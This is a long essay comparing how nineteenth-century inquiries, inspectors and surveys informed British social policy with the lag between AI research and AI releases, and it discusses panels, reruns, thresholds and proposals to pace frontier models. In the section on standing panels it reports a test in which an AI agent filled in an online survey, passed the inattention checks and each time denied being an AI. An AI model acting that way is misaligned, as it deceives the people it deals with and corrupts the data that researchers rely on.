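In *Big Structures, Large Processes, Huge Comparisons*, Charles Tilly (1984) argued that economics, political science, sociology and anthropology all grew out of nineteenth-century thinking about capitalism and the national state. Much of that thinking began as worry. After the revolutions of 1848, King Maximilian of Bavaria held an essay contest on remedies for material distress, and more than 600 people entered. One entrant, the master stocking knitter Johann Weinmann, blamed machines for ruining households, spoiling the forests and filling the workhouse.

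In Tilly's view, scholars inherited from people who lived through industrialisation the mistaken idea that rapid change dissolves social bonds and so causes crime, madness and rebellion. They also inherited more useful evidence from the reformers and officials of the time, who counted households, surveyed living conditions and published the results. This evidence eventually helped to discredit the idea.

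In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Henry Farrell describes anxieties about AI rather like those of the 1840s, but sees no equivalent of economics or sociology for studying it. He suggests that studying AI may eventually need a hybrid of computer science and social science. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, warns that if social scientists wait until AI systems are entrenched, they will only be able to document the consequences.

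The dates support Nelson's warning. Two classics Nelson discusses, W. E. B. Du Bois's *The Negro Artisan* and Max Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, appeared in 1902 and 1905, about seventy years after Britain appointed its first factory inspectors. Members of Parliament, doctors, lawyers and officials had done most of the research behind the early factory laws. A new discipline might well improve our understanding of AI, but judging by this history, it would come too late to help with the first decisions.

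### Two inquiries into child labour

Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, trace the campaign for a ten-hour day to 1784. Manchester's magistrates resolved that year not to let parishes apprentice children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. Parliament passed several Acts between 1802 and 1831 but relied on local justices and informers to enforce them. A worker who informed on a mill owner usually lost his job and could not find another nearby.

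In April 1832 a Commons committee under Michael Sadler, a Tory campaigning for a ten-hour day, began taking evidence. It heard 89 witnesses in four months, about half of them workers, and none testified under oath. Sadler called the witnesses for his own case first, and Parliament was dissolved before the other side could present its case. The manufacturers demanded a new inquiry by commissioners who would visit the mills.

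The government gave this commission only six weeks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Factory Act*. Workers' committees thought the commission was a trick and refused to give evidence. The commissioners produced their first report in about two months and, to general surprise, called for legislation. They found that children commonly worked as long as adults, that this damaged their health and kept many from school, and that the existing law was "almost entirely inoperative".

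The new inquiry also checked the evidence given to Sadler's. Harbor, in *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850*, gives the example of Joseph Hebergam, who had told Sadler's committee that he often had accidents at work but explained to the commissioners that he meant hurting his knuckles. Corrections like this damaged some of the stories, but the manufacturers had asked for the new inquiry, so the case for a law was harder to dismiss once the commissioners accepted it.

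The Factory Act followed in August 1833, sixteen months after Sadler's committee first met. It banned children under nine from most textile mills and phased in a limit of 48 hours a week for those under thirteen, who also had to attend school. Those aged thirteen to seventeen could work up to twelve hours a day.

The evidence mainly changed how the law would be enforced. Sadler's bill had required little more than a record of working hours, and his successor Lord Ashley wanted prison for a third offence. Neither measure would have made workers more willing to complain, and many had reasons not to. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult workers rather than the owners employed about half of those under eighteen. Some manufacturers suggested government inspectors instead, chiefly to hold their competitors to the hours they kept themselves.

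The government set the limits on working hours for political reasons. Mass meetings had made some kind of law unavoidable, but the government would not limit everyone under eighteen to ten hours a day. It restricted only the youngest to eight hours, which allowed mills to use two sets of children in turn and keep adults working for sixteen. Poulett Thompson, the minister who helped to carry the Act through, called the Act "an evil forced upon the Government".

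### Inspectors as researchers

The Act provided for four inspectors, who could enter any mill at work, question anyone and make binding rules. They had to report at least twice a year and meet twice a year to agree on a common approach. *State and the Steamboiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* notes that historians disagree about why the Victorian state grew but agree that inspection was crucial to its growth.

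The inspectors soon met problems that neither inquiry had solved. They could not establish children's ages, because England did not register births until 1837. The Act relied on medical certificates, some of which came from dentists and cow-doctors. A boy in Glasgow visited one doctor after another and sold the certificates he obtained. Robert Rickards, the inspector for Manchester, accepted certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. The Home Secretary objected at first, but the other inspectors eventually copied the system, and Parliament wrote it into law in 1844.

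Working hours were harder to check. Children could work at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, so owners could shuffle the children's shifts and breaks until nobody could tell how long each child had worked. Leonard Horner, another inspector, pointed out that neighbours could see a mill's lights at night but not whether a particular child had worked past the eight-hour limit. In his January 1839 report, *Inspectors of Factories*, Horner told the government that many owners and workers were evading the Act.

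Horner wanted children to work either before the midday meal or after it. An inspector could check this at a glance, and it left half the day for school. He recommended the rule to a Commons committee in 1840 and in his reports of 1841 and 1842, and the Factory Act of 1844 adopted it. The Act also required common mealtimes and fenced machinery, and it counted all young people's working hours from the time the first of them started work. Hutchins and Harrison credit the inspectors with the Act's most important sections.

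Their evidence about schools had less effect. One inspector found a class in a coal-hole, where the stoker taught in breaks from feeding the fire. Horner concluded that mill owners should not have to provide schools and that a local tax should pay for them. But when the government proposed schooling for factory children in 1843, Protestants outside the Church of England objected that the Church would have too much control, and the bill failed.

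### An economist's mistake

The best-known economic argument against shorter hours came from Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist. Senior imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital that sold goods worth £115,000 a year and ran for eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours. Each half-hour produced £5,000 of the year's goods. The first twenty half-hours replaced the capital, the next paid for wear and tear, and the last two supplied the net profit of £10,000. Senior concluded that shortening the day by an hour would eliminate the profit.

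A mill that runs for an hour less each day uses less cotton. In Senior's example, the £20,000 kept for materials and wages turned over about five times a year, so materials and wages cost about £100,000 a year. If these costs fell in proportion to output, the shorter day would reduce sales by £10,000 and costs by about £8,700, so net profit would fall by about £1,300, or 13%. The loss would be larger if workers kept their full pay, but Senior's conclusion depended on assuming that the mill bought as much cotton as before.

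An MP nevertheless used the argument in the Commons in 1844, and newspapers then pointed out what was wrong with it. The Commons was so divided that month that it rejected both a twelve-hour and a ten-hour limit. It passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847. *The Times* doubted that many members had changed their minds. Trade was too poor to give mills ten hours' work a day, so opponents could hardly say that the country needed twelve. Owners then revived the trick with shifts, and Parliament did not fix a standard working day until 1850.

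Inquiries did much less for the handloom weavers. Their wages had collapsed by 1820, but a royal commission did not begin to study them until 1837. Its final report in 1841, largely Senior's work, found little that a government could do to raise their pay. By contrast, a commission reported in the spring of 1842 on women and children working underground, some of them harnessed to coal trucks, and Parliament barred women and young children from working underground in mines later that year.

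### The statistical societies

Official inquiries depended on witnesses, who might be unusual or chosen for their opinions. The Manchester Statistical Society, founded in 1833, instead paid agents to go door to door and ask every household or school the same questions. Its survey of Manchester's schools showed that an 1833 government count had missed many of them. The Statistical Society of London, founded in 1834, pledged to exclude opinions from its publications.

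The societies left out opinions, but they still had to choose what to count, so they were not neutral. Bankers and mill owners were prominent in the Manchester society, which was more willing to investigate drains and schools than working hours in the mills. In 1842 the London society's journal published figures by Henry Ashworth showing that 5,061 of Bolton's 8,124 cotton workers were idle or on a four-day week. The figures were valuable, but Ashworth was a mill owner campaigning for free trade, and evidence of depression in a cotton town supported his case.

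The career of James Kay, a doctor and one of the Manchester founders, shows how such research could reach government. He described the city's poor in a pamphlet of 1832, and in 1839 he became secretary of the new government committee on education. His job included sending out school inspectors.

### How many children were missing from school?

Parliament acknowledged the shortage in 1833, when it began making grants to the two main religious societies that ran schools. It got its first thorough national count on 31 March 1851, when a voluntary survey of schools accompanied the census. Vision of Britain's *1851 Census of Great Britain, Education* gives 44,853 day schools in England and Wales, with 2,108,592 pupils. Two-thirds were private, but these averaged 24 pupils each, compared with 92 in the public schools.

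Horace Mann, who ran the survey, thought about a sixth of the population should be at school. Readers of his 1854 report used that standard to calculate that some 970,000 children were missing from school.

In 1858 the government appointed the Royal Commission on the State of Popular Education under the Duke of Newcastle, with Senior among its members. The *Newcastle Report* (1861) estimated that 2,655,767 children should have been on the books of a school and that 2,535,462 were, a shortfall of only 120,305.

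Schools had grown in the meantime, but most of the difference came from the standard used. The commission asked how many places would give every child *some* education, and its answer was equivalent to a place for about one person in 7.4. If it had applied Mann's one in six to the population of 19.5 million, it would have found about 718,000 children missing from school, six times as many as it did. The standard depended on how long a child ought to stay at school, which was a political question even though it looked like part of the calculation.

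Ministers adopted the parts of the commission's report that suited them. The commission proposed paying schools partly according to their pupils' examination results, and the government introduced a version of this in 1862. The change required no new Act and cut annual grants from about £813,000 to £637,000 by 1865. Schools responded by drilling children in the reading, writing and arithmetic that earned the grant. The commission also wanted county and borough boards to support schools from local taxes, but this was not introduced until 1870, and then in a different form.

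By then most urban working men who headed a household could vote, and a national league was campaigning for free and compulsory schools. The minister responsible, W. E. Forster, had sent inspectors to four large towns. They reported that a quarter of the 80,000 Liverpool children who needed elementary schooling attended no school, and another quarter attended schools that taught them nothing useful. Forster used these figures when he introduced his bill.

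The Education Act of 1870 required officials to compare the number of school places with the number of children in every district, and created elected school boards where the churches had not provided enough places. New schools therefore went where the evidence showed a shortage, but the churches and their opponents settled by bargaining who ran them and what religion they taught. Attendance became compulsory throughout England and Wales only in 1880.

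The table shows the delays, though the starting dates are a matter of judgement.

| Problem | Acknowledged | Main inquiry | Law | From problem to inquiry | From inquiry to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hours in mills | 1784 | 1832–33 | 1833 | 48 years | 16 months |
| Evasion of the 1833 Act | 1839 | 1840 | 1844 | 1 year | 4 years |
| Shortage of schools | 1833 | 1851 | 1870 | 18 years | 19 years |

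A child who was five and not at school in 1851 was 24 when the Education Act passed in 1870. Evasion of the 1833 Act led to an inquiry much sooner than the other two problems did, because inspectors were already in the mills and had a duty to report.

### Booth and Rowntree

The school boards also made a new kind of research possible. They employed visitors to find out why children were absent, and these visitors got to know nearly every poor family with children in their streets. Charles Booth, a shipowner, began interviewing them in 1886 for *Life and Labour of the People in London*. He sorted families into eight classes, coloured a map street by street, and concluded that 30.7% of Londoners lived in poverty. The final edition, in seventeen volumes, was completed in 1903.

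Seebohm Rowntree, of the chocolate-making family, did something similar in York in 1899 and published it two years later. His investigators collected information on 11,560 families, nearly all the working-class households in the city. He also defined poverty more exactly. Using recent research on nutrition, he calculated the least that a couple with three children could live on each week:

food (12s 9d) + rent (4s) + clothing, fuel and sundries (4s 11d) = 21s 8d

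About 10% of York's population lived in families whose income fell below Rowntree's minimum budget, which he called primary poverty. Another 18% seemed to have enough but still lived in obvious want. The second figure is much less reliable because it depended on the investigators' impressions. The first was harder to dispute because the budget allowed nothing for a newspaper, a tram fare or a glass of beer.

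These surveys made it harder to blame poverty mainly on drink or idleness, since low wages for regular work accounted for about half of primary poverty in York. They did not determine how the government responded. In 1891, Booth proposed a pension of five shillings a week for everyone over 65. Parliament introduced a pension in 1908, but only for people over 70 with low incomes.

### What governments were able to use

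Other countries connected research with policy in different ways. *States, Social Knowledge, and the Origins of Modern Social Policies* (1996), edited by the sociologists Dietrich Rueschemeyer and Theda Skocpol, compares several countries between the 1850s and the 1920s. Its main argument is that researchers affected how officials understood a problem, while governments affected what researchers studied by collecting some facts and not others and by giving certain experts a hearing.

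Industrial accidents are one of the book's examples. Courts had traditionally asked whose fault each accident was. Accident statistics showed that a certain number of injuries happened every year whoever was careless, so it made more sense to treat them as a risk of the trade and insure against them. Germany did so in 1884 and France in 1898. The French had access to much the same reasoning, but argued for many years over whether the state should compel employers to pay.

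The Norwegian government wanted to know what workers' insurance would cost. Its chief statistician, Anders Kiær, could not interview everybody, so in the 1890s he surveyed a sample chosen to resemble the population. Many statisticians at first rejected the idea that part of a population could represent the whole. Kiær's work on this policy question helped produce a method that nearly every survey of AI use now relies on.

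The comparison helps to explain the British cases. The factory inspectors had influence because they showed the government how to make an existing law work, which it already accepted as its job. Parliament took nineteen years to act on Mann's figures because it had not agreed that providing enough schools was its responsibility. A book about the origins of policies naturally covers less of the good research that led to nothing, so it may make researchers look more influential than they were.

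### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn based a theory on delays like these. In *Social Change* (1922), he argued that inventions often change material life before laws, customs and institutions adjust, and called the gap "cultural lag". His main example was compensation for injured workers. Dangerous machinery was common in American industry by about 1870, but the states did not begin to pass effective compensation laws until about 1910. Until then, an injured worker usually had to prove in court that the employer was at fault.

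Ogburn later set out how to show that a lag exists, which takes more than saying that the law is out of date. A researcher has to identify two things that depend on each other, show that they once fitted together, use dates to show that one changed before the other, and show that they now fit less well.

In 1929 President Herbert Hoover appointed a committee to survey social change in the United States. Ogburn directed the research, and the Rockefeller Foundation funded it. The committee's report, *Recent Social Trends in the United States*, came out in January 1933, with 29 chapters on subjects from population to leisure. The chapter on inventions, which Ogburn wrote with S. Colum Gilfillan, listed 150 effects of radio alone.

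*Recent Social Trends* (1933) was an impressive attempt to monitor technological change for a government, but it came too late for Hoover, who had commissioned it and had lost the election two months earlier. The work had begun around the time of the stock market crash, and by 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin complained that the report collected many measurements but explained little. William Ogburn, who had directed the research, then led a study for the next administration, *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), which tried to look ahead. It drew attention to television and the mechanical cotton picker, both of which proved important, and to growing crops in trays of liquid, which has mattered much less.

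Critics of the theory of cultural lag object that it treats technology as the sole driver of change, with everything else catching up. The history of the mills gives them some support. In a passage quoted by Hutchins and Harrison, a doctor explained in 1831 how meal breaks had disappeared. One manufacturer with urgent orders asked his workers to return from dinner five minutes early. Other mills did the same, five minutes became ten, and soon no owner could restore the break without losing money. Competition had lengthened the day without any new machine. Tilly likewise thinks that the phrase "industrial revolution" exaggerates the importance of technology and distracts from the changing relations between employers and workers.

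Ogburn thought that technology usually led in modern societies, but he allowed that ideas or religion could lead in other periods. His test of dates can be used without assuming that technology leads. A more serious problem is the word "lag", which implies that institutions ought to adapt to whatever engineers have produced. The Mines Act of 1842 stopped women's work underground rather than helping families adapt to it. A school that bans an AI tutor may be slow to adapt, or it may have good reasons, and the time that has passed cannot show which.

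### What depended on slow change

Booth could spend seventeen years on one survey because London's poverty in 1903 still resembled what he had found in 1886. Slow change also allowed Mann to publish three years after his count. In 1844 Parliament could use what the factory inspectors had learned over eleven years because mills still had much the same flywheels, shafts and shifts as in 1833. Similarly detailed rules for AI might describe systems that nobody used any longer.

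Slow change also left time to correct mistakes, but people were harmed in the meantime. Owners exploited the loophole in the 1833 Act for more than ten years, and a child who started work at nine in 1834 was an adult before Parliament closed it.

Other practices would have worked at almost any pace of change. The 1833 commission had a short deadline, visited the mills and reported in about two months. Its conclusion was credible partly because Sadler's committee, whose sympathies were opposite, had examined the same question. A government could arrange this deliberately, for example by asking a trade union and an employers' group to investigate the same AI scheduling system separately.

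The inspectors' legal right of entry did not depend on the slow pace of change either. A mill owner who obstructed an inspector risked a fine, whereas METR could study Anthropic only with the company's agreement, and the company redacted key evidence. Fixed reporting dates also helped, because inspectors had to describe what they found even if ministers did not want the information.

Until 1844 the inspectors could also make rules themselves, so Rickards could deal with false certificates without waiting for Parliament. That power is more useful when a technology changes faster, but it is also easier to abuse, and Parliament transferred it to a minister after eleven years.

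Rowntree's minimum budget has a similar advantage. He wrote down exactly what he counted, so he could return to York in 1936 and 1950 and see what had changed, even though he revised the budget as standards rose. A researcher could likewise define what it means for a clerk to check an AI system's decision, such as opening the file and reading the applicant's letter. Anyone could then count how often clerks did so before and after the next model was introduced.

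## How quickly research on AI goes out of date, and what can be done

Researchers who study AI have much less time than Booth and Rowntree had before their subject changes. The research lag is the time between when a study observes the world and when somebody can use its findings, and AI companies may release several models in that time. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives the example of an Oxford study which found that people often got wrong health advice from AI. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 by the time Axios wrote about the study.

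### How old are the models that researchers test?

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, collected 1,845 papers from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with each other, with people or with a set standard. The median time between the release of the newest model a paper tested and the paper's appearance was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. The share of papers that came out after the developer had released a successor to the newest model they tested rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026.

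More of the delay comes before submission than from the journals. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could also find the date the journal received the manuscript. By then, the newest model in each article was already a median of 299 days old, and the journal took another 137 days to publish. Of the articles published after the release of a successor model, 80.6% had also been submitted after its release.

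Faster peer review would therefore help only a little. Of the 538 articles for which Gabashvili could check both dates, 92% came out after the successor model. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, 74% would still have come out after the successor. The delay caused by journals may be somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because the records show only when the journal that published the paper received it. Time spent at journals that had already rejected the paper counts as time before submission. Only a third of the journal articles had a usable date.

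Gabashvili also cites Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), who examined 5,343 medical papers on generative AI. The newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The health papers in Gabashvili's own collection had the same median, although the two studies used different samples and definitions.

Whether the lag is still growing depends on how it is measured. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research. The average age of the newest model in each record rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Some increase was inevitable because few chatbots were old in early 2023. If researchers had kept testing the same families of models in the same proportions,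 the average would have reached nearly 33 months, but they switched to newer models quickly enough to avoid a little over half of that increase.

Gabashvili's median, by contrast, fell slightly, from 557 days in 2025 to 531 in 2026. But in the tenth of papers that tested the oldest models, those models were at least 996 days old in 2025 and at least 1,295 in 2026. The two results are compatible if most researchers are no longer falling further behind while a minority still test very old models, which would raise an average but not a median.

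Randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence in medicine, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial in the PubMed study tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of model rather than the length of trials. They found that 62% of the trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, and that the remaining trials were no further behind than other kinds of study.

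There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Only 22 trials tested a family still under development. The researchers also recorded each paper as testing the latest version of its model family available at publication, so a long trial of an early GPT-4 would count as a trial of the newest GPT-4. A team that began recruiting patients for a trial of GPT-3.5 in 2023 and finished in 2025 would seem to have chosen an abandoned model, even if the only reason was that the trial took two years.

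### How far behind are they?

A model's age does not show how much worse it is than its successors. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared models' capabilities using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. They found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. For the 12,668 with usable scores, they compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests.

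The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and larger model from the same company. The gap was 12.63 points in education and 3.09 in scientific reasoning. These figures leave out the months between testing and publication, when the best available model would have improved further.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when testing is assumed to have taken place. Fewer than one in five papers with readable full text gave the date, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed six months before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that stated a date and had a usable score, it was only 3.52. That may be partly because researchers who record dates also take more care to choose a current model, but the main figure could still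 be much too high. The direction of the gap is more certain, because it stayed positive under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

### An old study is not thereby wrong

In June 2026 a journal published a medical paper based on tests from autumn 2025 and February 2026. The American oncologist Prasad said the paper was already obsolete and concluded that academic medicine is too slow to study AI products.

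In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The studies were chosen for variety, so the results do not describe the whole field. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old, and 35 of the 40 studies had tested at least one model that already had a successor. An old result is still good evidence about the system tested. If GPT-4o answered 68% of questions correctly in September 2024, later models do not change that result, but it would be wrong to write that "large language models" answer 68% correctly. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts they examined draw conclusions about AI in general. They also warn that how far a tested model lags behind the best one does not show how wrong a study's findings are, since nobody knows which results would change in a rerun.

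Prasad is right about rankings and pass rates, which can change with one release. Other results stay useful longer. Newer models had appeared by the time one study of clinical guidelines was published, but *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on the study, defends it because it documented specific failures that later systems would have to avoid. Outside studies also serve as a check on companies. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that without them, the only checks on AI development are inside the firms.

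### Findings that expire and findings that last

The political scientist Munger, in *AI as Normal Science*, looked back on nearly three years of papers reporting that ChatGPT could or could not do something. Very little of this work was still relevant six months later, because "the knowledge decays to zero too quickly". The journal Munger co-edits now considers tests of a language model only if they compare models, places or, ideally, dates. It prefers to publish studies of who uses these systems, how they use them and what information they receive.

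One way to judge how long a finding will last is to ask what would have to change to make it false. The lifetimes in this table are guesses.

| Finding | What would make it out of date | Likely life |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misreads one in five tenancy agreements | A new model | Months |
| A third of a council's staff use AI each week | More staff starting, or some giving up | About a year |
| Staff stop checking drafts after a run of good ones | Different incentives, or software that makes them check | Several years |
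| A medical board decides who may prescribe | A change in the law | Often decades |

The error rate that the Oxford health study measured in its models went out of date quickly. The study also found that the errors arose mostly from how people asked their questions. That finding will probably last longer, because worried patients are likely to go on leaving out symptoms for years, but it still depends partly on the technology, since a newer chatbot might ask about the missing symptom.

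The ways professions control entry change much more slowly than AI models do. Handloom weavers could not keep newcomers out of their trade, whereas doctors have licences and boards. A study of how medical boards use that power would help explain why most members of Utah's board wanted to suspend an AI prescribing pilot, and its findings would not depend on which model the company had used.

All these audits cover tests of models, so the claim that studies of institutions last longer is partly an inference. Iacono makes the same claim about findings on trust, learning and workplaces, but as a proposal that still needs testing. The claim would be wrong if AI began to change institutions within months. Researchers could test it by showing law firms or schools the descriptions of them published in 2023 and asking which parts still hold.

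Some observations become more valuable with age. Nobody can go back and record how long a ward's nurses spent on notes before they had AI, but a hospital that is about to buy a system can still measure this.

### An illustrative sum

Suppose researchers begin observing how a town's solicitors use AI. The study takes 24 months, the regulator then needs 18 months to make a rule, and use of AI doubles every year. The growth over that time is

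growth = 2^(months from observation to rule ÷ 12)

Here that is 2^(42 ÷ 12), or about 11.3. If the solicitors used AI in 200 cases a month at the start, they use it in about 2,260 when the rule takes effect. Saving time at different stages has different effects:

| Change | Months | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 11.3 times |
| The journal's 137 days drop out | 37.5 | 8.7 times |
| Researchers report interim results after 12 months | 30 | 5.7 times |
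| The regulator agrees the rule beforehand | 24 | 4 times |
| Interim results and a rule agreed beforehand | 12 | 2 times |

Yearly doubling is only an assumption, too fast for some measures and too slow for others. The share of American workers using generative AI would grow only 1.7-fold in 42 months at its pace since late 2024, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. A slow study of who uses AI is therefore much more likely to remain useful than a slow study of what AI can do.

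### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive because firms have invested in it and other arrangements depend on it.

A council that tries an AI system for housing applications could drop it in the first month, but would have no evidence against it yet. Five years later, the council may have good evidence that the system treats some families unfairly. By then the system is harder to drop, because the staff who knew how to assess applications have left and the council has spent the money for their salaries on something else.

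Rapid adoption makes the dilemma worse because people come to depend on a technology sooner, while a study of its effects takes as long as before. Software is often easier to withdraw than a motorway, as Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT showed, but people cannot easily recover what they gave up when they adopted it. Researchers could therefore measure dependence directly, for example by asking whether the housing office could still process a week's applications without the system.

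Precedents such as the hand spinners help a little with the first half of the dilemma, because they suggest which harms to look for before there is any evidence about AI.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He recommended decisions that people can recognise as mistaken and reverse at low cost.

### Starting before the answer is urgent

A standing panel asks the same people or firms the same questions at regular intervals, so researchers with a new question already have participants and earlier answers for comparison. They can get results in weeks that would take a year with a new survey. Munger urges social scientists to maintain baselines and continuous measurements of this kind. In *All Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Trending*, Burnham praises Voteview, a website that publishes continually updated estimates of how liberal or conservative members of the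 US Congress are, as a living publication. Burnham also complains that universities give researchers little credit for maintaining one.

A newer problem is that a paid online panel on AI use could end up collecting answers from AI. Munger describes a test, reported at a survey researchers' meeting in May 2025, in which OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses websites, filled in an online survey. It passed every check meant to catch inattentive respondents, and when asked whether it was an AI, it said no every time. Recruiting people by post and interviewing some of them in person would reduce the risk, but at considerable cost. Panels are also better at showing that something has changed than at explaining why, so they can complement trials but not replace them.

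Researchers can also prepare a study before a model is released. They write the plan, obtain ethical approval and measure how people currently work, then begin the study when the model comes out. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable part of a trial, so that the trial can continue when a better model is released.

Upgrading an AI system during a trial changes what the trial measures. Suppose 20 of 40 clinics, chosen at random, receive an AI assistant, and its supplier upgrades it after six months. It saves four minutes per patient before the upgrade and seven minutes after. The average of five and a half minutes describes neither version. The researchers should compare the two groups of clinics separately in each period. They will need more patients to get equally precise results, but they will learn whether the benefit grows as models improve, which matters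 more than the average to a manager choosing next year's system.

### Keeping reports and rules current

The easiest remedy is for papers to state which model version they tested and when. Only 7 of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit identified the exact version of a model, and only 3 clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. Iacono proposes that authors add a short note at acceptance listing newer models and which conclusions they might affect. Where an important conclusion is likely to change, authors would choose a small set of difficult cases in advance, rerun them on the new model and publish the result as a dated supplement, leaving the original paper intact.

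Authors could do a small rerun of a chatbot test in days. Reruns are less useful for a study of people, since nobody can repeat two years of a tenant's dealings with a housing office. It is also unknown whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one, which Iacono lists among the questions for future research.

Agreeing on thresholds in advance saves time in making the rule instead. A council might decide that if staff approve more than 5% of the AI's housing decisions without opening the file, a second person must review every refusal, starting the following month. Councillors would then debate what is acceptable before anyone knew whom the findings would embarrass. In the calculation above, this saves more time than any other single change.

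Thresholds can fail in two ways. Staff might meet one without serving its purpose, for example by opening every file but reading none. People may also disagree about whether somebody has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It helps to name the person who will take the measurement, preferably somebody who does not work for the organisation being measured.

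Making rules reversible is the most direct way to follow Collingridge's advice. A legislature can give a rule an expiry date, or allow a practice only as a pilot, as Utah has done with AI prescriptions. Officials can then act on weak evidence because they expect to decide again. But a hospital has little reason to invest in complying with a rule that may expire in a year, and companies may find it easier to let a rule expire than to argue for its repeal. Reversing a rule also cannot undo some of its effects, such as the three years a child has spent with a poor AI tutor.

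An expiry date on a rule also does little good if nobody has collected evidence by then. When the legislature passes the rule, it should decide what to measure and who will pay for the measurement.

### AI as a research tool

AI can shorten studies of AI. Gringras and Salahshoor used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort 112,303 records, far more than two people could have read closely. Iacono produced the audit in two days with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which suggested studies, compared dates, checked calculations and drafted text, while Iacono opened the sources and made the decisions. Iacono points out that the audit included no comparison with working unaided. The case therefore shows what is possible, but not how much time AI saved.

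Burnham expects AI to cut the cost of studies that use data from the web much more than that of experiments on people. Suppose the 24-month study of solicitors consists of 9 months of planning, analysis and writing and 15 months of following people. If AI reduced the 9 months to one, the study would take 16 months, and use would grow about sevenfold instead of elevenfold before the rule applied. That is a worthwhile gain, but the study would still need 15 months to follow people.

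Researchers may do too much of whatever has become easy. Testing a chatbot on a thousand questions is now very easy, but the findings go out of date soonest. Watching a planning office for a year is nearly as slow as ever. Burnham thinks researchers may instead turn to slower, more expensive designs because fewer competitors can attempt them. Funders could encourage this by paying for fieldwork.

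Burnham also expects AI reviewers to check a paper's code and results on the day its authors submit it. Journals may need this help. Gabashvili cites a study of the journal *Organization Science* which found that submissions rose and writing quality fell after generative AI arrived. But AI review of AI-assisted work is not an independent check, and a wrong release date can pass from search to calculation to conclusion before anyone notices.

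### Slowing AI down

Governments or companies could slow the technology instead of speeding up research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay by Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

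*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turns the argument into proposals for legislation. After training a new frontier model, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic will begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

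The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. A 24-month study takes eight to twelve times as long, and a journal's median handling time of 137 days also exceeds it. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not 60, and a small rerun of test cases would fit easily into either.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" and did not propose it to help social scientists. The wait applies to research inside the company, so by itself it would not slow the spread of models already on sale.

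A waiting period for new AI models would not delay later models by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These numbers depend on assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but even a delay twice as long would be shorter than a one-year trial.

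Other critics want a much longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, and that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he is almost speechless at how inadequate the 14-day offer is. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

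The main argument for pausing AI development is the danger of losing control of AI, but a pause would also help social research. Firms and schools would go on adopting existing models while the models stayed the same. Researchers could then report the results of a two-year trial while people were still using the system they had tested, just as the factory inspectors could report on mills that were still running.

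With a wait of 60 to 90 days, researchers would have to prepare almost everything beforehand. If they had already chosen the test cases, recruited the panel and agreed on the threshold, they could use the wait to run the tests and report before the company started using the model to help develop its successor.

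## The research agendas now proposed

Preparing a study before a new model comes out helps only if researchers have chosen a question worth asking. Since 2024, groups including university economists, social theorists, the AI company Anthropic and the Indian government have published lists of questions about how AI will affect society.

### What they want to find out

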